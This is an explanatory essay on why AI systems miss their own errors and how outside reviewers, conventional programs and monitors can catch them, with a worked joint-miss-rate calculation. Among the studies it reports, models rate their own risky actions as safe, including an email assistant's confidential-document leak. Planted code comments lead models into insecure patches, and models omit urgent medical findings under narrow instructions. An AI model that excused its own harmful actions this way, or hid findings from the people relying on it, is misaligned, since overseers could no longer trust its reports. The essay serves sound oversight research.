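# External observers with different blind spots as a remedy for AI self-monitoring failures

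## What is proposed, and the terms it needs

AI systems now do much of their own quality control. A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits and runs software for a user, typically drafts a change, reads it over, perhaps runs some tests, and reports that the work is finished. Rereading takes little effort and is often useful, but a model that misunderstood something while writing may misunderstand it again while reviewing. One proposed remedy is to hand the check to something whose mistakes have different causes: another model, a conventional program, a person or an outside organisation.

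GitHub, the software-hosting company, published a good example in April 2026. In its tests, a coding agent's patch to the search function of Open Library, an online catalogue of books, contained a loop that handled four categories of search filter. The loop stored every category under the same name, so each one overwrote the last. Three of the four were missing from every search, and the program raised no error. Suppose the agent reviews this patch itself and approves it.

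The agent acts as an *observer* when it reviews the work, where an observer is anything that examines a system's output or conduct and returns a verdict. The review is a *self-check* because the agent is reviewing its own work. It would still be a self-check if a fresh session of the same model did the reading, or if the agent wrote a test program and relied on the result. Approving the broken loop is a *miss*, and rejecting a correct loop would be a *false alarm*. An observer's *miss rate* is the share of real errors it fails to flag, and the *joint miss rate* of two observers is the share that both fail to flag.

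A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that rejects every patch misses nothing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a poor trade-off between the two among ten models that reviewed pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, written for the same request. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No model distinguished the correct program from the wrong one in more than 19% of the pairs.

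A *blind spot* is a class of errors that an observer misses much more often than it misses errors in general. If a reviewer overlooks a fifth of all bugs but four fifths of silent overwrites, silent overwrites are a blind spot. The term was in use in AI research by 2019, when MIT's *Identifying Artificial Intelligence 'Blind Spots'* described a self-driving car whose sensors register an ambulance and an ordinary large car as the same thing, so the car fails to pull over for the ambulance.

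Two observers can have the same blind spot because of a *common cause*, such as shared training data, a shared document or a shared specification, that makes them fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that a language model readily produces patterns to which it assigns a low probability of being wrong, and tends not to flag them in review for the same reason. This may be why the Open Library loop looked right twice.

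Shared failure modes are only one reason that checkers miss errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) distinguishes them from two others: a checker may approve nearly everything, or the errors may be too subtle for it to detect. Switching to a differently trained observer, even one from another company, addresses only the shared failure modes.

### The argument in premises

GitHub's own remedy was a review agent named Rubber Duck, which runs on a model from a different *model family* (models that share a developer, a base model or an architecture). When Anthropic's Claude writes the code, OpenAI's GPT reviews it, and since May 2026, as GitHub (2026) announced, Claude also reviews GPT's work. GitHub's stated reason is that a model reviewing itself brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

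1. The system makes errors of certain recurring kinds.
2. Its self-check shares causes with those errors, and therefore misses many of them.
3. Some other observer does not share those causes, or shares fewer of them, and is able to recognise the errors.
4. That observer's alarms reach someone who can act on them.
5. So the system and the observer together catch more errors than the system catches alone.

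GitHub reports that adding a GPT reviewer to a mid-sized Claude model closed 74.7% of the gap between that model and a larger Claude model on a set of difficult programming problems. This supports the conclusion but doesn't show which premise explains the gain. GitHub compared the pair with the mid-sized model alone, not with that model reviewed by a second copy of itself, so the gain could come from using a reviewer from a different model family or simply from having a reviewer.

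Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did include the second copy in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 competition-programming tasks to two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, and had each review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run code, and returned a final program. Codex alone solved 71.6% of the tasks. Its own review raised that to 84.5%, and Claude's review raised it to 89.7%. Claude alone solved 91.4%, but Codex's review lowered that to 82.8%, repairing three broken programs and breaking thirteen working ones.

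Each agent was an outsider to the other, with whatever differences in training that implies, but only Claude was useful as a reviewer, so premise 3 has to include the ability to recognise the errors as well as the absence of a common cause. Claude was already the better programmer, however, and Codex's drafts after Claude's review were slightly worse than the programs Claude wrote itself. Claude's reviews may therefore have helped mostly because Claude was more competent, and only a little because it was different from Codex.

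Rubber Duck only partly meets the requirement that alarms reach someone who can act. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer does not change files. It returns its critique to the main agent, which considers it before continuing. The agent that let the error through therefore decides how to respond to the warning. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a firmer arrangement for the company's own coding agent. A separate checker can stop a risky action before it runs, and after repeated refusals the system halts and asks the user how to proceed.

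### What "different" can mean

People who propose an outside observer often call it independent or structurally separate, but they do not all mean the same kind of separation. An observer can differ from the system in how it was built, what evidence it sees, and whom it answers to.

Most of the machine-learning work concerns how observers are built. GitHub and Xiang and colleagues pair models from different developers, which is a modest form of *design diversity*, or building redundant components in deliberately different ways so that they fail on different inputs. Ghanem warns that a vendor's name is weak evidence of such diversity, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on common base models. Static analysers, which scan code for known classes of fault, and proof checkers, which test each step of a formal proof, differ far more because they do not learn from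 that data at all. The blogger henryaj draws the same contrast in *You've got it* between terrain-following radar, which is a separate device that watches for the ground rather than a worse pilot, and two copies of Claude, which have "the same idea of what 'good' looks like".

An observer built like the agent it checks can still use different evidence. An *evidence source* is a separate record or measurement against which an observer checks an action. The checker in Anthropic's auto mode is itself a Claude model, but it sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. henryaj calls having Claude check Claude tempting fate, and that worry is compatible with the design, because withholding the explanations removes one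 common cause of failure but leaves the shared training in place. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how much evidence can matter. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, they asked nominally weaker models to judge patches by stronger agents. Given the results of decisive tests, two of six reviewers classified all 122 held-out cases correctly, and a reviewer's size did not consistently predict its quality.

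*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026), a philosophy-of-science paper, addresses whom the observer should answer to. Sawaf argues that judgement must sit outside both the reasoning system and the company that runs it. Sawaf takes refereeing as the model case and argues that a football team officiating its own match is not refereeing at all. The paper proposes a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users that would inspect everything passing in either direction, apply rules written by public authorities, and stand outside the operator's chain of command.

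Looser versions of the idea are older and more widespread. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes "AI checks and balances", in which some AI systems would criticise and supervise others, so that the whole might be safe even if no single system was. Contributors to AI-safety forums have extended this to large networks of agents that watch one another from different angles. Adding agents strengthens such a network only to the extent that they fail independently, and there is little reason to expect that of agents built from one model.

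All these proposals involve two senses of independence. *Failure independence* means that one observer missing an error makes it no more likely that another misses it. *Organisational independence* means that an observer is not chosen, paid or directed by the party it checks. Verification standards have long used organisational independence as a proxy for failure independence. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for software verification, calls for a verifier that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem objects that two firms can meet all of those conditions, yet license the same AI model and share its blind spots. Conversely, a developer that runs a proof checker on its own code has an observer with very different failures but no organisational independence.

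Sawaf's argument shifts between the two. It diagnoses a problem of failure, that an evaluator which is the same system will drift when the system drifts, but its remedy concerns authority. A judgement layer under public control could still run on a model with the same training as the one it judges, and the change of ownership would not help it detect the missing search filters. Organisational independence does give people a reason to believe the verdict. Sawaf's phrase is that capability is not legitimacy. Even an excellent audit gives outsiders no independent verification if the auditor is on the firm's payroll. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes a related point, that even perfect self-verification would settle correctness but not who accepts responsibility.

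Failure independence is a property of a pair, not of a single observer. Ghanem notes that a verifier may be independent of one builder but correlated with another, and that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has already lost some independence from the machine.

### Can a system see its own blind spots?

Some advocates of outside observers claim that a system cannot see its own blind spots, however good it becomes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a version of this. Let $P_A(s)$ be what an agent $A$ perceives when shown a stimulus $s$. Suppose two stimuli produce the same percept, so that $P_A(s_1) = P_A(s_2)$. Anything the agent reports about a stimulus is a function of its percept, so its reports on the two are the same and cannot reveal that they differ. MIT's car has this problem with ambulances. It can learn of the difference only from an agent that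 can tell the two stimuli apart, which in MIT's example was a person giving feedback.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) goes further, arguing that every finite rule-based system has security limits it cannot identify, and that adding rules, patterns or parameters will not fix this. Sawaf makes a similar claim about drift, describing the defect as structural and not something better engineering can fix.

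Suppose the agent writes a short test for the Open Library patch that sends a search query and checks that there are four filter categories. The test finds only one. This reveals the error even though the model had not identified the loop or anything else as a possible fault, because the count comes from executing the code, which does not depend on how the model misread it. Similarly, a proof checker rejects an invalid step however probable the model rated it. These are ordinary self-checks, and they catch errors that the system did not anticipate.

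The strong claim becomes empty if "outside" covers whatever happened to catch the error. A defender can answer that the processor or the proof checker was the outside observer, but by that definition an agent with a command line already has one, and the claim gives no reason to bring in another model, let alone another organisation. Sawaf allows that self-evaluation is reliable where the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's, which leaves room for the counterexample. A proof checker comes close to meeting that condition for the properties it covers.

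The result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* holds, but it is narrower than the slogan. It concerns percepts of stimuli that the agent encounters separately, and running a test gives the agent a new percept. The paper also acknowledges that a model can report what it has failed at. The argument in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* applies to any finite syntactic system, which seems to include a second AI model used as a reviewer. If the theorem holds, it counts against the remedy as much as against self-monitoring.

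Self-checks can also work without tools. Codex improved its own drafts by nearly thirteen percentage points just by rereading them, although Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own. *VeriHarness* (2026) offers some reasons why a fixed model can catch its own errors. Several attempts at one task may disagree, which exposes a point worth checking; a reviewer can focus entirely on one claim; and a targeted look-up or recalculation can turn up evidence the model did not look for while writing.

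These self-checks have a limit, which is what makes the strong claim appealing. Ghanem points out that a test suite written by the process that wrote the code inherits that process's assumptions about what the code should do. If the agent had misread the request and believed that one filter category was wanted, its test would check for one category and pass. Likewise, a proof is only as good as the specification it starts from, and methods that compare a model's answers with one another cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A self-check therefore often shares a blind spot with the work it checks, though it does not have to.

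The weaker claim is that a system misses its own errors more often than a suitable outsider would. The argument needs this to hold only for the relevant errors, because it concludes only that more errors get caught. Unlike the strong claim, the weaker one can be false for a particular system and outsider, so it needs evidence. Some evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images. It found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models, even with authorship hidden and after allowing for each model's general leniency.

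It is harder to show that an outside reviewer helps because it is different, and not just because it is more capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. One fresh review by the same model plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model, as the weak claim predicts. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song concludes that the experiment does not separate the effect of difference from that of capability, and also could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

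## How a system's own checks miss its errors

Song's experiment could not show whether an outside reviewer helps because it is different or because it is more capable. The original model might also have caught the errors itself with a different kind of check. Researchers have begun to test this by varying how a model checks its work while keeping the model the same. Their experiments point to four causes of missed errors: leniency towards recent work, failure to use knowledge the model has, checks that cover too little, and instructions that narrow what a model reports. Changing how the model checks its work removes much, but not all, of the problem without a new observer.

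### Leniency towards work the model has just done

A chat with a language model is a record of alternating turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. When a coding agent writes a patch and the user then asks whether it is correct, the patch sits in one of the model's own turns. If the user instead pastes the same patch into a new chat with the same model, it sits in the user's turn.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets. The main coding test used issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with test suites. Each model wrote a patch and then rated its correctness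 out of ten, in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new chat where the patch appeared in the user's turn. The test suites showed which patches worked.

Their measure of a good rater is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one working patch and one failing patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the working patch has the higher rating, with ties counting half:

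$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect rating, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated its patch in a new chat, 0.92 when it did so in its next reply, and 0.89 in the same reply. In pairs of one working and one failing patch, it therefore put about 1 in 100 in the wrong order in a new chat and about 11 in 100 in the same reply. Most of the decline came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

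These AUROC figures describe one rater, not an average over ten models, and that rater is Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper's text but GPT-5 in a figure caption. The 0.99 also looks very high next to the results in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, where no reviewer distinguished correct programs from wrong ones in more than 19% of pairs, so I would be wary of expecting it elsewhere. The drop matters more than the starting point, and the same pattern appears in the other datasets.

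In the security dataset, the researchers planted code comments, posing as notes from maintainers, that invited insecure practices, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulation where an email assistant leaks confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new chat and at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

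Telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues told models, in a new chat, that a patch was their own or another model's, or said nothing about its origin, and the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The strong bias appears only when the patch is in the rater's own turn and the rater really produced it. When the researchers placed another model's patch there, the bias in the coding tests mostly shrank or disappeared, and the AUROC returned to 0.99. They suspect that the model somehow recognises its own answer, but they have not established the mechanism. Giving the model a larger budget for reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

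Developers can therefore overestimate how well their monitor works. A team that tests its monitor on a fixed set of patches from other sources will measure 0.99, but will get only 0.89 when it deploys the monitor on the agent's own patches. How large the problem is in long agent sessions is unknown, because the experiments used short, simple tasks. The bias is also less consistent outside these tasks. When the researchers presented ready-made essays as the rater's own, seven of the ten models became harsher on average.

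A model checks its own patch more accurately in a new chat than in response to a follow-up question, so developers can improve a self-check by changing the set-up. They have a reason to prefer the follow-up question, since it lets them reuse computation from the existing conversation, but it makes the check less accurate. Anyone who replaces a follow-up question with a reviewer from another company changes both the model and the conversation, and may credit the new model with a gain that a new chat would have produced.

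A new chat would not help with *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own text over alternatives, which Khullar and colleagues distinguish from the effect they found. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference in 2024 to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced it to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it in any chat. Later work found a similar preference for the output of related models. This fits the finding in *Verification Mirage* that models accept their own wrong answers too readily even when they aren't told who wrote them. A reviewer that finds different text predictable might help reduce this leniency.

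### Errors that a model corrects only in the user's text

If someone asks a model what 1 + 1 is and inserts "The answer is 3" as the beginning of its reply, many models will stop there without correcting the error. If the same sentence appears in the user's message instead, these models will politely explain that the answer is 2, so they leave the error in their own reply despite having the information to correct it.

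Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, built a test on this contrast to separate two explanations for an uncorrected error: the model lacks the knowledge to correct it, or has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Earlier research had struggled to tell these apart. Huang and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at locating a reasoning error but could fix it once told where it was. Tsui's test holds the error constant and changes only whose turn contains it. The *self-correction blind spot* is the proportion of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

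$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer on trivial questions 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 57%. This use of "blind spot" is narrower than the general one because it refers to where an error appears, not what kind of error it is.

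Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. Across 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It also appeared outside arithmetic. In a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of errors in the user's turn but only 9.6% of the same errors in its own.

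The likely cause is training data. People who write example answers for a model usually submit a final version with their mistakes removed. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several widely used collections of training examples. In the conventional collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections generated by *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on the conventional collections gets few examples of an answer being corrected partway through, so it tends to continue from its own errors as though they were correct.

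Several results support this explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced it by 76.0%. The test was mathematical, but more than 98% of those examples came from non-mathematical sources, which suggests that the model learned a habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which has a switchable reasoning mode, recovered from 11.7% of the errors with the mode off, 84.3% with it on, and 86.8% with it off and "Wait" added.

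Tsui also studied the internal activity of two models, from the Llama and Qwen families. Tsui recorded this activity just after an error and took the average difference between cases where the error was the model's and cases where it was the user's. Subtracting this difference during processing makes the model's activity after its own error more like its activity after a user's error. Over a moderate range, larger subtractions led the models to correct more of their own errors, while random changes of the same size mostly had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal activity in this direction, so there seem to be at least two largely separate ways to trigger a correction.

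For planted errors, then, the observer does not have to be a different model. The "outsider" in this experiment is the same model reading the same sentence in another position. Tsui points out that a multi-agent system may reduce the problem by passing one agent's output to another as input, and that argument also holds if both agents run on the same model. The 64.5% figure comes from models without a reasoning phase, so it is weak evidence about an agent that reasons at length before it answers.

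Planted errors are an easy test, however, because a model can easily spot a mistake it would never have made, such as "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in factual answers, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn, as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors, though this was still an improvement, since they had corrected none of them the first time.

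Tsui treats the recovered share as a lower bound on the errors a model had the knowledge to catch, since a model may also fail to use its knowledge when the error is in the user's turn. Even so, rearranging the conversation left many errors unfixed. The case for a different observer is strongest for these errors, provided it has knowledge or evidence that the original model lacks. Tsui's experiment did not test whether another model would catch them, and some may be hard for every model.

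The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why a new chat restored nearly perfect ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study while a change of turn recovered so little in Tsui's. Khullar and colleagues requested an explicit rating against a rubric and measured whether failing patches ranked below working ones. In Tsui's basic example, nobody asks the model to check, and it gets credit only if it objects and reaches the right answer. The tasks and most of the models also differ, so the two results cannot be combined into one miss rate.

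### Checks that cover too little

An agent can also check its work by writing code. These checks matter most when the agent writes a program that will run without it, such as one that adds servers to a website as traffic grows. Running the program takes far less computation than consulting a model at every step, but no model monitors the program as it runs, so the agent is alerted to repair it only if the program contains a check that raises an alarm.

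Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, asked whether agents that write good programs also write good checks. They used five settings: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated web service that needs the right number of servers, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. Agents built on up to seven models wrote the programs and improved them by running them and studying the failures. The main results come from OpenAI's Codex, running a newer model than the one Xiang and colleagues tested. Some program formats required the agent to state the assumptions behind each rule and write a check for each assumption. Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions did not mention that a failed check would call the agent back. The improvement process kept a new version only if it performed the task better,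 so agents were not rewarded for writing better checks.

The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment, for example by altering what an action does, delaying an observation, or changing the meaning of an app's response. Separate AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes, and the researchers confirmed that the task was still possible. A program counted as failing if its average score fell below half its original level. A detector counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the program's ten trial runs.

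Codex's own checks missed 52% of failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the web service and 89% in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in Craftax, which had just eight. For example, in Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again. Rescues fell to zero, but the check never failed because it had nothing to evaluate.

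The researchers compared these checks with two simple detectors of their own. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when a run's success count, such as the number of rescues, falls below half the program's normal average. The *general monitor* records the usual ranges of many statistics over 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a new run falls outside those ranges. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of failures missed, and the second is the share of needless alarms, meaning alarms on programs that kept working after a change.

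| Setting (number of failures) | Codex's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Web service (25) | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld (28) | 89% / 0% | not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax (8) | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

The general monitor missed few failures in the first three settings, but it reacted to almost any change, harmful or not. It would suit a system where false alarms do little harm. In Seaquest and Kangaroo, the outcome rule missed only slightly more failures than the general monitor, or fewer, and raised far fewer needless alarms. The rule requires the program to measure its own success, and in AppWorld the program cannot check whether its report is correct.

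Codex's own checks missed failures because they did not examine the parts of the run records that contained the evidence. More sensitive alarms would not have solved this, because many of the checks also failed from time to time in normal play. In Seaquest, a rule that raised an alarm whenever any single check failed would have missed only 11% of failures, but it would also have raised alarms in 79% of unchanged runs. When Cao and colleagues instead added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the run records to the existing checks, misses fell to 4% in Seaquest and in the web service and to 15% in Kangaroo.

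Codex could write much better checks when the researchers gave new sessions one extra paragraph explaining that the program would run alone, that its environment might change, and that only a failed check would call the agent back. Misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had wrongly predicted in writing that the checks would still miss many failures.

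Codex achieved this differently in the two settings. In Seaquest, all 16 of the newly instructed programs included a deadline for making progress on rescues, which none of the 16 standard programs had. Without those deadlines, they would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as before. In AppWorld, where no outcome was visible, the programs obtained the same information by separate routes and compared the results. For instance, they might ask an app for a filtered list and also filter the full list themselves. The improvement also brought more alarms, which rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged Seaquest runs.

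The monitors' performance depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed nothing but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs. Using a new session did not improve the monitors. When asked to write a separate monitor for Seaquest after the program was finished, the original session produced monitors that missed 27% of failures, while a new session of the same model produced monitors that missed 33%. A new session helps a model judge a patch it has just written, but gives it no information about which measurements a monitor should include.

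A clearer instruction fixed the problem for Codex, but three open models gained little from the same paragraph. In AppWorld, their checks still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures with it, compared with 94%, 51% and 86% without it. The 51%, for Mistral-Medium-3.5, is misleadingly low because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day regardless of what happened. These models may need an outside observer, which can be very simple where the outcome is visible. In the web service, the checks of six models other than Codex missed 65% of failures, while the outcome rule missed 5% and raised no needless alarms. AppWorld is harder, and the general monitor also missed about 60% of the open models' failures there. Codex might have written better checks for the open models' programs, but the researchers did not try this.

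Missed alarms mattered because Codex could usually have repaired the failures. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm across Seaquest, the web service and AppWorld. They also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which a change made the program fail. With no calls for repair, the program achieved 35% of its normal task value. Its own checks raised that to 46%, and the general monitor raised it to 81%. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer but keeping the same checks would have added only about one percentage point. The proposal for outside observers assumes that alarms reach someone who can act on them, but in these tests Codex usually received no alarm even though it could have made the repair.

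The exact miss rates are uncertain. Five environmental changes produced 187 of the 295 failures across all Seaquest programs, and few programs outside Seaquest and AppWorld had checks. The 95% intervals for the miss rate, which pool the author models and allow for variation in both programs and changes, are 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo, and 73% to 93% in AppWorld. Only AppWorld's interval lies entirely above 50%. The improvement process also never selected programs for their ability to detect failures. A process that did might produce better checks without any special instruction.

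### Findings outside the assigned task

The extra paragraph worked because it changed what Codex treated as the purpose of its checks. But instructions can also lead a model to leave out something important that it would otherwise report. Psychologists call a similar effect in people inattentional blindness. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to a scan.

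Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for an AI counterpart to inattentional blindness. The main study gave four models 64 written descriptions of chest scans, so the models did not have to find anything in an image. Each description included a lung nodule and a second, more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. Shin used three different instructions: report all significant findings, provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

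With the open instruction, the models reported the urgent finding almost every time. When the instruction asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, the models never reported the urgent finding. Shin calls the difference the *inattentional gap*, and counts it only where the model reported the finding under the open instruction, which rules out an inability to recognise it. Testing only the assigned task would not have revealed the problem, because in a later run GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases while omitting the urgent finding in 80%.

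One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause the effect in humans, who miss the gorilla because someone has told them to look for something else. The objection is still persuasive for the strictest instruction, which forbade any mention of the urgent finding, but it is weaker for the nodule work-up, which forbade nothing. In both cases the finding goes unreported, and people who rely on the report can't tell that the model could have mentioned it.

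Susceptibility varied between models, and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 reported none of the urgent findings under either narrow instruction, although there were only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up instruction and 21 for the strict one. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83–96% of the urgent findings, including 96% when Shin forbade it to mention other findings and said doing so would count as a failure. The effect was also weaker in 36 driving scenarios with more striking hazards, such as a child entering the road. Models asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead reported the other hazard in 58–97% of cases.

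Shin then had GPT-4o-mini write nodule reports for 24 of the scan descriptions, and none of the reports mentioned the urgent finding. Shin gave a second model, the critic, each report and the original description, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. With the critic's additions, the urgent finding was reported in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions with no urgent finding, the critic raised three false alarms but did not invent an acute condition in any of them.

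The critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed from the original model in both developer and instruction. Shin did not test GPT-4o-mini as its own critic, which would have separated the two effects. The main study suggests that the instruction accounted for most of the effect, since GPT-4o-mini reported nearly every urgent finding when asked an open question, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted about half of them when asked for a nodule work-up. GPT-4o-mini might well have recovered most of the findings on a second reading with the critic's instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 provides better evidence for using a different model, because it was largely unaffected by the narrow instructions even without a critic.

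These experiments are small, with scenarios built from templates and language models judging the answers, and Shin gave the critic only an open instruction. If a narrow instruction affects critics the same way, a reviewer asked only whether a patch fixes a reported bug might leave out a security flaw that it would have mentioned in an open review. Using another company's model would not necessarily help if it received the same request. When told to report only the nodule, all four of Shin's models omitted the urgent finding in all 64 cases, so any pair of them, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, would have had a joint miss rate of 100%.

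## The probability that two observers miss the same error

Unlike Shin's models under the strictest instruction, most observers catch some errors and miss others. If two code reviewers each miss 10% of real errors, the share that both miss could be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on whether they miss the same ones. Multiplying the two rates, which gives 1%, is correct only if the reviewers' misses are statistically independent. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how far to trust a system built from several separately written programs, and their mathematics also applies to observers.

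### The formula

Let $x$ be a particular error, such as the broken loop in the Open Library patch. Observer A misses it with probability $a(x)$, and observer B with probability $b(x)$. A language model may catch an error on one run and miss it on the next, so these probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a conventional program that always returns the same verdict, the probability is either 0 or 1, and the derivation is the same.

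Suppose that A and B do not see each other's verdicts. For a given error, the luck that decides A's verdict has no effect on B's, so both miss the error with probability $a(x)b(x)$. The joint miss rate $J$ is the average of this product over all the errors that turn up in practice, with common errors counting for more than rare ones. Writing $E$ for that average:

$$J = E[a(x)\,b(x)]$$

Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the two observers' overall miss rates. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ measures whether they rise and fall together from one error to the next:

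$$\text{Cov}(a,b) = E\big[(a(x)-\bar a)(b(x)-\bar b)\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $E[a(x)b(x)] - \bar a\,\bar b$, and therefore

$$J = \bar a\,\bar b + \text{Cov}(a,b)$$

Multiplying the miss rates of observers A and B gives the probability that both miss an error only if the covariance between their misses is zero, as it is when their failures are independent. The covariance is positive if B is unusually likely to miss the errors that A is unusually likely to miss, and negative if B is unusually good at catching them.

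The product depends on how well the observers recognise errors, and the covariance depends on whether they share causes of failure. Premise 3 requires both to be low. For Shin's models under the strictest instruction, $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ were always 1, so the covariance was zero. The models therefore met the definition of failure independence, but their joint miss rate was still 100%.

The formula no longer holds if B reads A's verdict before deciding. If B tends to defer to A's approvals, the joint miss rate will be higher than the formula's value.

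### A worked example

Suppose a tenth of errors are hard for observer A. These might be silent overwrites like the one in the Open Library patch. A misses 82% of them and 2% of the rest, so it misses $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.82 = 10\%$ of all errors. A developer is considering four candidates for a second observer. The *twin* has the same miss rates as A and finds the same tenth hard. The *complement* also has the same miss rates, but finds a separate tenth hard. The two *even* observers find every error equally hard, and miss 10% and 30% of them respectively.

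For the twin, the joint miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 = 6.76\%$$

For the complement, a tenth of the errors are hard only for A, another tenth are hard only for the complement, and the remaining eight tenths are easy for both:

$$0.8 \times 0.02^2 + 2 \times (0.1 \times 0.82 \times 0.02) = 0.36\%$$

| Partner for A | Own miss rate | Product | Covariance | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that it also misses |
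|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 10% | 1% | +5.76% | 6.76% | 67.6% |
| Weaker even observer | 30% | 3% | 0 | 3% | 30% |
| Equally accurate even observer | 10% | 1% | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Complement | 10% | 1% | −0.64% | 0.36% | 3.6% |

The weaker even observer misses three times as many errors as the twin, yet it leaves fewer than half as many joint misses. The twin would be the better partner only if an even observer missed more than 67.6% of all errors. These figures exclude false alarms, and a weak observer that raised many of them could still be a bad choice.

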